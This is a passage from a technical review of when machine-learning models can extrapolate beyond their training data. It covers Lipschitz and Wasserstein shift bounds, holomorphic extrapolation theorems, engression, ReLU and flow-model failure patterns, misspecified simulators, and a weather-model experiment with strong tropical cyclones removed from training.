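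*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) calculates how large M must be. Suppose the target is made of two equally likely bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres D apart. The noise is a single bell curve, so the noise values that become one mode lie right next to those that become the other. The noise is densest at this border, but the target has very little probability halfway between its modes. The generator must therefore stretch the noise there by at least the ratio of the two densities, which is exp(D²/8). This ratio is 7.4 when D is 4, about 3,000 when D is 8 and about 5 × 10²¹ when D is 20.

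A generator with a smaller M must put some probability in the wrong place. In the two-valued example, X is equally likely to be −1 or +1 when the reading is 0. Salmona and colleagues prove a bound for fully separated modes, which implies that a generator with M = 1 misplaces at least 34% of the probability at that reading, and one with M = 10 misplaces at least 4%.

They also trained three kinds of model on 50,000 samples from two bell curves 20 apart. A variational autoencoder, which like a GAN produces each sample in one pass through a network, placed many samples in the gap. A GAN left the gap emptier but lost parts of the target distribution. When they held the GAN's constant below 1 in another test on two-mode data, it produced only one mode. A diffusion model reproduced both bell curves even though its network had a fairly small constant, probably because sampling applies the network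 many times, so the whole process can stretch its input far more than one pass can. However, on noisy images of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, the diffusion model kept the digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions.

Sampling in fewer steps gives up some of this flexibility. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) shows that if a flow's velocity has Lipschitz constant ρ, sampling in n steps can stretch distances by a factor of at most (1 + ρ/n)ⁿ. For ρ = 3, this bound is about 20 for a continuous path, 9.4 for four steps, 6.3 for two and 4 for one. *One-Step Generative Flows from Unpaired Data* (2026) proves that straight-line paths cannot have a velocity with a finite Lipschitz constant when noise and data points are paired at random and the modes are strongly separated.

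The same limit applies to conditional models. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) considers models that learn from demonstrations to map a state to a distribution of actions. For a given state, the number of modes that can each receive a fixed share of the probability grows with the ratio of the generator's constant to the distance between modes. Limiting this constant to improve the guarantee far from the data may therefore increase the average error on the data.

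### When the whole input distribution shifts

Users often want to know a model's average error over all the inputs it will meet. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, prove the standard bound for a distribution shift:

average error in use ≤ average error in training + (L + C) · W1(training inputs, inputs in use).

As in the proof for single inputs, moving an input by one unit changes the error by at most L + C. The smallest average distance needed to move the training inputs onto the inputs in use is W1, so the average error rises by at most (L + C) times that distance. Guerra and colleagues state the result for models that return a single answer, but the same steps work when the error is the W1 distance between a predicted distribution and the true posterior.

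This shift bound is loose for single inputs. If every input in use is the same reading, W1 is the average distance between that reading and the training readings. For standard normal training readings, L = C = 1 and an average error of 0.001, the bound is 12 at a reading of 6 and 1.6 at a reading of 0. The simpler form of the bound for single inputs gives 6.7 and 0.10. It is tighter because it uses only the training readings near the input, whereas the shift bound averages the distance over all of them.

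The shift term grows with dimension. Adcock and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, with sides of length 1 in training and 1 + s in use. Multiplying every coordinate by 1 + s turns the training distribution into the one in use and moves each coordinate by s/2 on average. Because these moves are at right angles, the total distance grows like s·√d. When s = 0.1, the distance is 0.05 in one dimension and between 0.50 and 0.58 in 100 dimensions.

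With L = C = 1, the bound in 100 dimensions therefore adds at least 1 to the training error, which is a lot for such a smooth function. Over the original cube, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.32 in any number of dimensions, so a model that always returned the function's mean would have an average training error of at most 0.32.

More training data can lower the training error but not the distance between the two cubes, and some of the added error is unavoidable. In 100 dimensions, only about one point in 14,000 from the larger cube lies inside the smaller one, and the average distance to the smaller cube is 0.17. Given the fooling function and its negative, every learner therefore has an average error of at least 0.17·C for some function that fits the training data. With L = C = 1, this minimum is about a sixth of what the shift bound adds.

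Errors in practice can be much smaller than the bound allows. Adcock and colleagues trained networks on a ten-variable formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a simulation of fluid flow, then tested them on shifted inputs. Although the Wasserstein distance stayed large, the errors kept falling as they added training data, but more slowly than on the training distribution. For a formula describing an electrical circuit, a hundredfold increase in data cut the error about 6-fold on the original cube of inputs and 2.4-fold on a cube 1.3 times as wide. These functions are far smoother than a Lipschitz constant alone implies, which allows stronger theorems.

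The shift bound also needs a limit on L, because a small Wasserstein distance guarantees nothing by itself. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study classifiers trained on generated data and applied to real data. If the real inputs lie outside the region the generated ones cover, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the generated data and wrong on almost all the real data, however close the two distributions are, by switching its answer abruptly between the two regions. Lipschitz limits on both the classifier and the truth rule this out and restore a bound.

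To show that a classifier can be accurate on generated images yet fail on the photographs they recreate, Odunlami and colleagues used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. They trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled photographs. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the photographs. This did not happen with ordinary training on generated images alone. Across 90 network designs trained that way, those with lower error on generated images generally had lower error on photographs too. Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, since the generated images alone cannot rule out a classifier that fails on photographs.

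## Assumptions under which extrapolation is provably possible

The fooling functions that defeat every learner are zero at the data and rise as steeply as the Lipschitz constant permits. A user who has grounds to rule out such functions can prove much stronger guarantees far from the data. In September 2026, Adcock and colleagues ruled them out with a far stronger smoothness assumption. Under that assumption, the error outside the training cube goes to zero as the training set grows, whereas the additive shift bound includes a penalty that more data cannot remove.

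### Holomorphic functions

A function is holomorphic if it extends to complex numbers and has a derivative there. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are holomorphic, and so are their ratios wherever the denominator is not zero. Near any point, a holomorphic function equals a power series, so its exact values on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere it extends. A holomorphic function that is zero on an interval is therefore zero everywhere, which rules out the fooling functions.

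Real data are finite and contain small errors, so this fact can be useless in practice. In the example where X is either −1 or +1, the laboratory might have only readings between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability that X is +1 is a holomorphic function of the reading, so its exact values in this range determine its value at a reading of −1, which is almost 0. But throughout the range the probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴³, which no experiment could detect. A usable theorem has to limit how much errors grow between the training range and the test inputs.

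### A bound that multiplies the training error

Adcock and colleagues use a distribution-shift constant, D, to measure how much the difference between two models can grow from the training distribution to the test region. Both models belong to the class that the training procedure chooses from, such as all polynomials up to some degree. Each pair has a ratio, which is their largest difference anywhere in the test region divided by their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution. D is the largest ratio for any pair in the class. If D is 50, two models with a root-mean-square difference of 0.001 over the training distribution differ by at most 0.05 anywhere in the test region.

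Write near(f, g) for the root-mean-square difference between f and g over the training distribution, and far(f, g) for their largest difference in the test region. Let f be the true function, f̂ the trained model and g any other model in the class. Then

far(f, f̂) ≤ far(f, g) + D·near(f, g) + D·near(f, f̂).

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. First, far(f, f̂) ≤ far(f, g) + far(g, f̂). Since g and f̂ both belong to the class, far(g, f̂) ≤ D·near(g, f̂). The second use gives near(g, f̂) ≤ near(f, g) + near(f, f̂). Combining these inequalities gives far(f, f̂) ≤ far(f, g) + D·(near(f, g) + near(f, f̂)).

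The last term is the training error multiplied by D, so it shrinks with the training error if D does not grow faster. The first two terms are small if the class contains some g that is close to f in both regions. Only the test region enters the bound, so every test input may lie outside the training cube.

### One variable: 1/(1 + x²)

Suppose a user fits polynomials of degree n to data between −1 and 1 and applies them between −w and w. Demanet and Townsend studied this case in 2019. D is then at most n·ζ(w)ⁿ, where

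ζ(w) = w + √(w² − 1).

How large w can be depends on where the function stops being holomorphic. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth on the whole real line, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. The guarantee extends along the real line up to the edge of the largest ellipse with foci −1 and 1 that has neither point inside it. Since i is √2 away from each focus, this ellipse crosses the real line at √2, so the guarantee stops short of √2, or about 1.41.

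At w = 1.2, ζ is 1.86, and for degree 10 the bound on D is about 5,000. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives a D of about 580. Even with the smaller value, a training error of 0.001 could become an error of 0.58.

With perfect data on the whole interval, the best degree-10 polynomial has a root-mean-square error of 0.000025 between −1 and 1. At 1.2 it gives 0.384 instead of the correct 0.410, an error about a thousand times larger. The error at 1.2 shrinks roughly like 0.77ⁿ as the degree n increases. At 1.5, past the limit, raising the degree makes the predictions worse. The correct value there is 0.31, but the best polynomials of degree 8 and 10 give 1.17 and −0.71.

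A higher degree also amplifies errors in the data. At degree 50, D at 1.2 is about 4 × 10¹³. To keep the fit stable, a user has to raise the degree slowly, which gives up most of the accuracy. If D can grow only as fast as the square root of k, where k is roughly the number of data points, the error at 1.2 falls as k^−0.21. Reducing the error tenfold then takes more than 60,000 times as much data.

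### Many variables

The main theorem covers functions of any number of variables, even infinitely many. The training inputs are spread evenly over a cube where each variable runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs may come from any distribution on a box where variable i runs from −wᵢ to wᵢ.

Each variable has its own ellipse and a weight bᵢ, which is larger if the function is less smooth in that variable. A budget B limits the ellipses. The function must be holomorphic for every choice of ellipses such that, after multiplying each bᵢ by the distance the ellipse reaches past 1 and adding up the results, the total is at most B. A number p between 0 and 1 describes how quickly the weights fall from one variable to the next, with a smaller p meaning a faster fall. The box is allowed if the sum of

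bᵢ · (ζ(wᵢ)^(2/p − 1) − 1)

over all variables is less than B. With m training points, the largest error in the box then falls like m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, with high probability.

If all sides have the same length, the condition becomes

w < (r + 1/r)/2, where r = (1 + B/b)^(p/(2 − p))

and b is the sum of the weights. Take a budget ratio B/b of 3 and p = 1/2. Then r is the cube root of 4, about 1.59, and w must be below 1.109. Each side can therefore grow by about 11%, and the error falls like 1/m. With p = 2/3 the sides can grow by 25%, but the error falls only like 1/√m.

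A budget ratio of 3 means the function is holomorphic out to 4 in every variable at once, so the condition uses only a small part of the available smoothness. Extrapolation can reach much further in very smooth variables. At p = 1/2, the share of the budget that lengthens one variable's side by 11% can stretch the side of a variable with a thousandth of the weight to 7.2 times its original length.

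Adcock and colleagues describe a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one variable, errors inside the training range fall exponentially with the degree, but errors from stable extrapolation fall only as a power of the degree. In many variables, errors typically fall only as a power of the amount of data even inside the cube. When extrapolating to a box with equal sides that meets the condition, errors fall at the same power, with a larger constant.

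A model of many variables needs only low-degree polynomials, which amplify errors little. A polynomial in one variable with 990 terms has degree 989, and its D at w = 1.1 is about 10¹⁹⁰. In 43 variables, 990 terms are enough for any polynomial of degree two. For these polynomials, D is 92 on the original cube and 111 on a cube with sides 10% longer. Low-degree polynomials are accurate only if the function depends weakly or very smoothly on most of its variables, as the falling weights require.

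### The experiments

Adcock and colleagues fitted polynomials to a product of 32 simple fractions, one per variable, which is holomorphic as far as w = 3. The theorem guarantees convergence only up to w = 1.34, but at 1.6 and 1.8 the errors also fell with more data. The same happened when later variables had longer sides, with the 32nd side 16 times its original length. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

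The other experiments used neural networks. After rescaling, the aircraft-wing formula has limits between 2.1 and 9 in nine of its ten variables, where it stops being holomorphic, and no limit in the tenth. Networks with 15 hidden layers of 150 units learned it from 10 to 1,280 examples, with 30 repeats for each training-set size. The test boxes extended every side by the same fraction of the distance to its limit. In every box, the squared error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. For a formula describing a piston, a hundredfold increase in data cut the error about 7.6-fold on the original cube and 2.6-fold on a cube 1.4 times as wide, which almost reaches the formula's nearest limit, at 1.5.

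Two experiments used Fourier neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. In the first, a network learned to predict the swirling of a two-dimensional fluid, governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, from its initial state. It was trained on 150 to 4,800 simulations with smooth initial states and tested on rougher ones. The rougher the initial states were, the more slowly the error fell as the training set grew. In the second, a network learned to predict the pressure of a fluid in porous ground from a map of the ground's permeability. It was trained on smoothly varying maps and tested on maps with abrupt edges, including some with eight separate discs. The error again fell as the training set grew, but slowly.

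### How far the theorem applies

The experiments did not use the theorem's procedure, which is impractical because it solves a separate least-squares problem for every candidate set of polynomial terms and keeps the best fit. The neural-network version uses hand-built networks that imitate these polynomials, with only certain values allowed in the hidden layers, so it performs no better than the polynomials. Both versions also need to know the test box in advance. The experiments used ordinary networks without this information, and no theorem yet explains why they did so well.

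The logarithmic factors matter at realistic training-set sizes. The theorem allows at most m/log⁴(m) polynomial terms, which, with natural logarithms, is 27 for a million training points and less than one for 1,280. Errors in the training values also limit the guaranteed accuracy. If each value may be off by 10⁻⁶ and p is 1/2, the best guarantee is on the order of 10⁻⁴.

The theorem also applies to targets with a single correct answer for each input. That answer can be a function, so in principle it could be a posterior density, but the training set would have to contain that density for every training reading. A conditional generative model is trained on only one draw of X for each reading, which is a very noisy substitute for the density, and the theorem's noise term does not average such errors away.

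Training data cannot establish that a function is holomorphic. A function that equals 1/(1 + x²) up to x = 1.1 and then has a kink would produce the same data between −1 and 1 as 1/(1 + x²) itself. The evidence has to come from knowledge of the problem. For many families of differential equations, including common models of heat flow and diffusion, mathematicians have proved that the solution is a holomorphic function of the equation's parameters. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that other scientific problems lack this property.

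### Noise that enters before the nonlinearity

An assumption about where randomness enters can also justify extrapolation, and it applies directly to conditional distributions. Most regression models assume that nature computes a curve g at the condition x and then adds noise, so that the outcome is g(x) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume instead that the noise comes first:

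outcome = g(x + noise).

The noise then shifts the input sideways, and outcomes near the edge of the data contain information about g beyond the edge.

For example, suppose the outcome is g(x + noise), where g(u) = u³, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, and the training data include no x above 2. The median outcome at any x is g(x). The highest outcome at x = 1 is g(2) = 8, which is also the median at x = 2, so the noise must reach as far as 1. The highest outcome at x = 2 must therefore be g(3). That outcome is 27, so the median at x = 3, beyond the training data, is also 27.

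Shen and Meinshausen prove that this works for any smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing curve that is not straight, if the noise is symmetric and the model is correct. With unlimited data, g is known up to the last training condition plus the largest noise value. In the example, this determines the lower three quarters of the outcome distribution at x = 2.5, half of it at x = 3 and none of it at x = 4. If the slope of g lies between 0 and C, two models that agree on the training data can still differ by up to C/4 in W1 at x = 3. Without the noise assumption, they could differ by up to C.

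A model can use this information only if it learns the whole distribution of outcomes, because a fit to the mean or to a single quantile discards it. Shen and Meinshausen therefore propose engression, which trains a network with the energy score. This score is proper, meaning that it is best on average when the predicted distribution is the true one. In a test on air-quality data, they predicted nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons, training only on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon measurements. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, and then its repeated fits began to diverge moderately. Networks of the same design that learned only the mean gave widely scattered predictions immediately outside the range.

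If noise is added after the curve is applied, engression can be wrong without warning. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic curve with data at only two conditions. For the curve x + x² with data at x = 1 and x = 2, engression converges to the straight line 4x − 2, which passes through both medians. At x = 4 the line gives 14 instead of 20. They regard this line as a useful fallback, since an ordinary quadratic fit to two conditions could give any value there.

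This assumption is partly testable from data. If the noise is added before the curve is applied, outcomes spread out more where the curve is steeper, whereas noise added afterwards spreads them equally everywhere. The test fails for a straight line, because its slope is the same everywhere. The laboratory's posterior is y/2 + z/√2, which equals (y + √2·z)/2, so the same training data could arise with the noise added before or after. If it is added before, the readings below 3 determine the posterior at every reading, because normal noise has no upper limit, and the diverging families A and B are impossible. If it is added afterwards, both families remain possible.

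### Derivative bounds carried past the data

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) assumes that a function behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope in each direction stays between the lowest and highest slopes found within the data. A function that only rises within the data therefore cannot fall outside the data. A Lipschitz constant limits only steepness, so it would allow the function to fall as steeply as it can rise.

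Between x = −1 and x = 1, the slope of 1/(1 + x²) ranges from −0.65 to 0.65, and the function equals 0.5 at x = 1. If the slope stays within that range beyond x = 1, the function must lie between 0.18 and 0.82 at x = 1.5. If instead the second derivative stays within its own range on the interval, −2 to 0.5, the function must lie between 0 and 0.313. The true value is 0.308. Both ranges contain it because the function satisfies both assumptions, while the polynomial fits fail at this point. However, the second range widens with the square of the distance from x = 1, and at x = 3 it runs from −4.5 to 0.5.

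As with the Lipschitz envelopes, the midpoint of the range is the single prediction with the smallest worst-case error. Pfister and Bühlmann also divide the width of the range by the standard deviation of the noise to obtain an extrapolation score. A score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolating exceeds the noise. The score can be zero far from the data if the function does not change in that direction, so it is a more relevant measure than distance alone.

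To extrapolate a distribution, the method applies the same limits to its quantiles. Suppose the laboratory keeps only readings between −3 and 3. Every quantile of its posterior has a slope of exactly 1/2 in that range, so the upper and lower limits coincide, and the 90% interval for X at a reading of 6 runs from 1.84 to 4.16. This interval is correct if the posterior follows the same formula outside that range. In family A, the posterior at 6 is centred at 7.5, so the interval almost never contains X.

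The data cannot reveal this failure, because the assumption concerns only what happens outside their range. The laboratory that has data on the two-valued X only for readings between 0.5 and 1.5 has the same problem. It finds a slope of almost zero and concludes, with no extrapolation uncertainty, that X is also +1 at a reading of −1, where X is almost certainly −1. A user can test the assumption by withholding the outermost data and checking whether limits computed from the rest contain them. Passing this test supports the assumption only as far out as the withheld data extend.

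### Symmetries, separate causes and physical laws

If a function has a known symmetry, a model can use it to map an input far from the training data to one within their range. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of a function with period 1, which is determined everywhere by its values from 0 to 1. A model that first subtracts whole periods from its input has the same error at 60.3 as at 0.3, so any guarantee at 0.3 also holds at 60.3.

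In the two-valued example, +1 and −1 are equally likely and the instrument's error is symmetric, so the posterior for a reading of −1 is the mirror image of the posterior for a reading of +1. A laboratory that knows this can use readings between 0.5 and 1.5 to predict correctly between −1.5 and −0.5, where the derivative bounds failed. The symmetry does not help at a reading of 6, because its mirror image, −6, is also outside the training data. Data can test a symmetry only where they include both an input and its image.

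Other assumptions concern new combinations of familiar conditions. *SEDGE* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a generative model trained on examples that meet each of two requirements, but none that meet both. It assumes that features of the output determine whether it meets each requirement. If the two requirements depend on separate, independent groups of features, the model can learn each group from the examples that meet its requirement and then combine them. These assumptions fully determine the distribution of outputs that meet both requirements.

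Requirements that share a feature are generally not independent. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the request is for a peacock eating ice cream, and the beak matters to both parts. They show that a model can still construct some outputs that meet both requirements if some version of the shared feature occurs with each requirement separately. Recovering the distribution, even approximately, also requires assuming that the missing combinations are rare in reality. Independence cannot be tested on the training data, because two requirements that never occur together are dependent in those data even if they are independent in reality.

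A physical law can fix the form of the answer at every input and leave only a few constants to estimate. Suppose the laboratory knows that its instrument adds normal error to X but has to estimate the variance v of that error. The centre of the posterior is then y/(1 + v). If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is 1.02, the centre is wrong by 0.01 at a reading of 2 and by 0.3 at a reading of 60. The error grows with the reading but remains 1% of the correct value. Weather simulations rely partly on known physical laws to forecast temperatures beyond the historical record.

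Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. They contrast this with applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants, where the mechanism is only partly understood. Training data can contradict a proposed law within their range, but a good fit there is little evidence that the law holds outside it. In one of their simulations, a straight line fitted curved data about as closely as it fitted linear data, with typical errors of 0.30 and 0.31, but gave misleading predictions beyond the range. Evidence that a law holds further out has to come from other experiments. For the laboratory, that means testing the instrument on known quantities large enough to produce a reading of 60.

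## Experiments with inputs outside the training range

Experimenters can measure a trained model's accuracy outside its training range if they have the correct answers there, which may come from a formula, a simulator or real records withheld from training. In such tests, some models fail badly and others stay accurate, depending largely on the input's direction from the training data and on the network's design.

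### Networks that continue in straight lines

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along any straight path away from the origin, every unit's output eventually stays positive or stays at zero, and from then on the network's output changes at a constant rate. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary training makes this happen close to the data. They trained networks on curved functions and then fitted a straight line to each network's predictions outside the training range. The R² of the fit, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line, was always above 0.99.

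They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a fixed value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

The R² value measures how close the predictions are to a straight line, so inaccurate predictions can still have a high R². Suppose a network fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 with its slope at that point, which is 2. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. In the experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated poorly on quadratic, cosine and square-root formulas. Close to the edge of the data, though, a straight line can be a good approximation. At x = 1.1, the network in the example is wrong by only 0.01. The straight-line result is therefore compatible with the experiments by Adcock and colleagues, in which networks kept improving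 with more data on somewhat larger cubes.

A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only when the training data surround the origin. The functions x and |x| are equal for every positive x, and a ReLU network can represent both, so positive examples alone do not determine which one it learns. Xu and colleagues proved that 2d examples, one in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes, are enough for a linear function of d variables. When they restricted some variables to negative values in the training data, or fixed one variable at a constant, the extrapolation errors became much larger.

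Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other functions. Networks of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic well with two layers but failed with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

A designer who knows part of the calculation can build it into the neural network. For example, the shortest distance to a point in a road network can be found by adding the distance to each neighbouring point and the length of the road from there, then taking the minimum. If the neural network takes the minimum by design, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks built this way could handle graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths absent from training. They also tested the principle on finding the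 largest number of connections at any point of a graph and on predicting the motion of several interacting bodies. These experiments support using known structure to extrapolate, but the method depends on the designer choosing the right structure.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

Networks for images and text often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that these networks' predictions tend towards one constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is a probability of 10% for each class. For a model that predicts a bell curve, it is the overall mean and spread of the training answers.

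The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets and tested on altered or different inputs, such as noisy images, drawings in place of photographs, and product reviews from other users. A small classifier was trained to distinguish each test set from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the test set was. The more easily the classifier could distinguish them, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant. This held for image and text networks and for three training losses. For networks that predicted bell curves, the predicted variance rose with unfamiliarity, so the drift toward the constant is not just a general shrinking of the outputs.

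The explanation is that a layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions in which the training examples vary. Unfamiliar inputs have a smaller component in those directions, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the network's layers, and the fixed bias terms come to determine the output. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the signal in one of the final layers to zero. The remaining output, which came from the accumulated effect of the bias terms, closely matched the best constant prediction.

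The training loss determines whether the constant is a cautious answer. In one task, a network predicted the reward for naming each class or abstaining, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the constant prediction favours abstaining. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 4, a blind guess would earn +0.01 on average, and drift towards the constant would favour guessing. This drift is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error, and they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs.

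### When each pattern occurs

A single model can show both patterns. Suppose a linear model predicts the posterior's centre from the readings of the instrument with two displays. All its weights start at zero, and it learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In training both displays always show the same number, y, so both weights receive the same adjustments. Each ends at 1/4, which gives the correct centre, y/2.

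At (6, 6) the model returns 3, which continues the straight line through the training data. At (1, −1) the two contributions cancel and the model returns 0, which is the average of X and therefore the best constant prediction. It also returns 0 at (10, −10). The model's output continues linearly as inputs move further along the direction of the data, but stays constant as they move away at right angles.

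The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Xu and colleagues moved inputs with a few variables outward from the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues changed high-dimensional images and text in ways that reduced the component the weights respond to. Scale still matters for unfamiliar images, because multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten in a ReLU network without bias terms. Even a weak signal would therefore grow if the input values became large enough.

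Outside the training range, a surrogate whose predictions drift towards the average will underestimate a peak, and one that continues a slope may overestimate a quantity that levels off. Knowing these patterns helps a user anticipate the kind of error, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions.

### Conditional flows that blow up

A conditional normalizing flow can fail much more dramatically. Hong, Park and Chun examined this in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022), which concerns tasks such as recovering a clean image from a degraded one. Many of these flows use affine coupling layers. Such a layer leaves half of the variables unchanged and uses them, together with the condition, to compute a scale s and a shift t for the other half. From data to noise, the direction used in training, the layer computes v = s·u + t. Sampling reverses the step:

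u = (v − t)/s.

Sampling divides a difference in v by s, so it doubles the difference when s is 0.5. If s falls to 0.001 for an unfamiliar condition, sampling multiplies the difference by 1,000, and two such layers in a row can multiply it by a million. Hong and colleagues call this an exploding inverse. They produced it in a two-dimensional problem by giving the flow unfamiliar conditions, and traced it by comparing the variance of each layer's values under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They then confirmed in full-size imaging networks that certain unfamiliar conditions lead to erroneous samples.

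The straight-line pattern may explain how s becomes so small. Flows commonly compute s as the exponential of a network's output, which keeps it positive. The average training error does not limit s outside the data, and if the network's output continues in a straight line there, s changes exponentially. With a slope of −1 per unit of condition, s is 20 times smaller 3 units beyond the edge of the data and 22,000 times smaller 10 units beyond it.

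The two-dimensional experiment also included flows with spline layers, which replace the single scale with a curve made of several pieces. Keeping the curve's slopes between fixed limits prevents any single layer from stretching a difference by more than a known factor. This bounds the generator's Lipschitz constant with respect to the noise, which prevents explosions but does not make the predicted distribution correct.

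Exploding inverses can also occur on familiar inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) describes a flow trained on photographs of faces that could not reliably reconstruct an image after mapping it to noise and back. Some errors were too large for the computer to represent. Similar failures occurred on unfamiliar images and on samples drawn from the model itself. These explosions are visible, but a failure is harder to notice in a flow matching model, which can turn an invalid condition into a plausible sample.

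### Posterior estimates from a wrong simulator

In neural posterior estimation, the laboratory trains a conditional model on simulated pairs of X and Y, and the user then applies the model to a real measurement. A simulator is misspecified if no setting of its unknown quantities reproduces the real distribution of measurements. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes misspecification as a common hazard in science because every simulator is an idealisation.

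Misspecification can cause two separate errors. Suppose the laboratory takes 100 readings of the same X and gives the model their mean and variance. The simulator sets the standard deviation of the instrument's error to 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. The real readings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4.

The first error would affect even an exact calculation. Under the simulator's assumption, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with centre 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The correct values are 0.48 and 0.20, so the posterior is overconfident by a factor of two. It still has a clear meaning, because it would be the correct posterior if the assumed error were correct. According to the same study, standard likelihood-based sampling methods with enough data settle on the parameter value that brings the wrong model closest to the truth in KL divergence.

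The second error comes from the network and is unrelated to the physics. In the simulations, the variance of 100 readings stays near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and a million simulations would most likely contain none above 2. A variance of 4 is therefore far outside the training data. The variance contains no information about X here, so the network should ignore it, but training may achieve this only approximately. If the network wrongly moves the posterior's centre by 0.05 per unit of variance, the effect is about 0.01 for typical simulations and hard to notice. At a variance of 4, the shift is 0.15, or 1.5 of the posterior's stated standard deviations, yet the result still looks like a confident measurement.

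In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly and Frazier (2026) also attribute unreliable posteriors under a wrong simulator to extrapolation. They add that some simulated settings produce extreme data, which makes it harder to train an accurate network near the real measurement. Their method gives more weight to simulations that resemble the measurement and uses a form of posterior estimation designed to tolerate incompatible data. On two synthetic problems and one real one, it was more stable, more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods. Weighting alone could not have solved the example with 100 readings, because the simulator produces almost no data with a variance near 4.

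A more direct remedy is to collect some real measurements whose true answers are known. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tests this on four tasks where the simulator is wrong. All the reported error measures fell as the number of these calibration measurements grew. Among the methods it compares, ordinary neural posterior estimation sometimes returned several peaks where the true posterior had one. MFNPE often gave a very narrow posterior that missed the true value, and RoPE gave posteriors that were too flat.

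One task was to estimate the amplitude and frequency of a damped pendulum using a simulator that left out the damping. The amplitude estimates were less accurate as a result, but the frequency estimates stayed accurate because damping hardly affects the frequency. An error in the simulator can therefore make one estimate unreliable and leave another usable, and a single measure of how unusual the measurement is would not show which is which.

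Without known answers, the mismatch between real and simulated measurements does not determine the correction. Suppose the laboratory's real readings centre on 5 and the simulated ones centre on 0. The instrument may add 5 to every reading, or the real values of X may centre on 5. For a reading of 5, the correct centre of the posterior is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the original model's answer of 2.5 is wrong in both. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) makes the same general point and resolves the ambiguity by assuming that reality differs from the simulator by a corruption that leaves the physical meaning of the unknown quantities unchanged. A user must justify this assumption from knowledge of the instrument.

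### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment with withheld data. The experiment tested whether FourCastNet, an NVIDIA weather model, could forecast storms stronger than any tropical storm in its training data. FourCastNet predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as its next input. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

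Sun and colleagues prepared five training sets using data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, but the researchers measured strength by pressure in ERA5, since stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. Pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Categories 3 to 5, and pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours to Category 5.

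| Version | Samples removed from 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter, with strong cyclones kept | Similar to Full |
| noTC | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Those with such pressures in the tropical Western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
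| noNA | Those with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that met their definition of Category 5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per training set.

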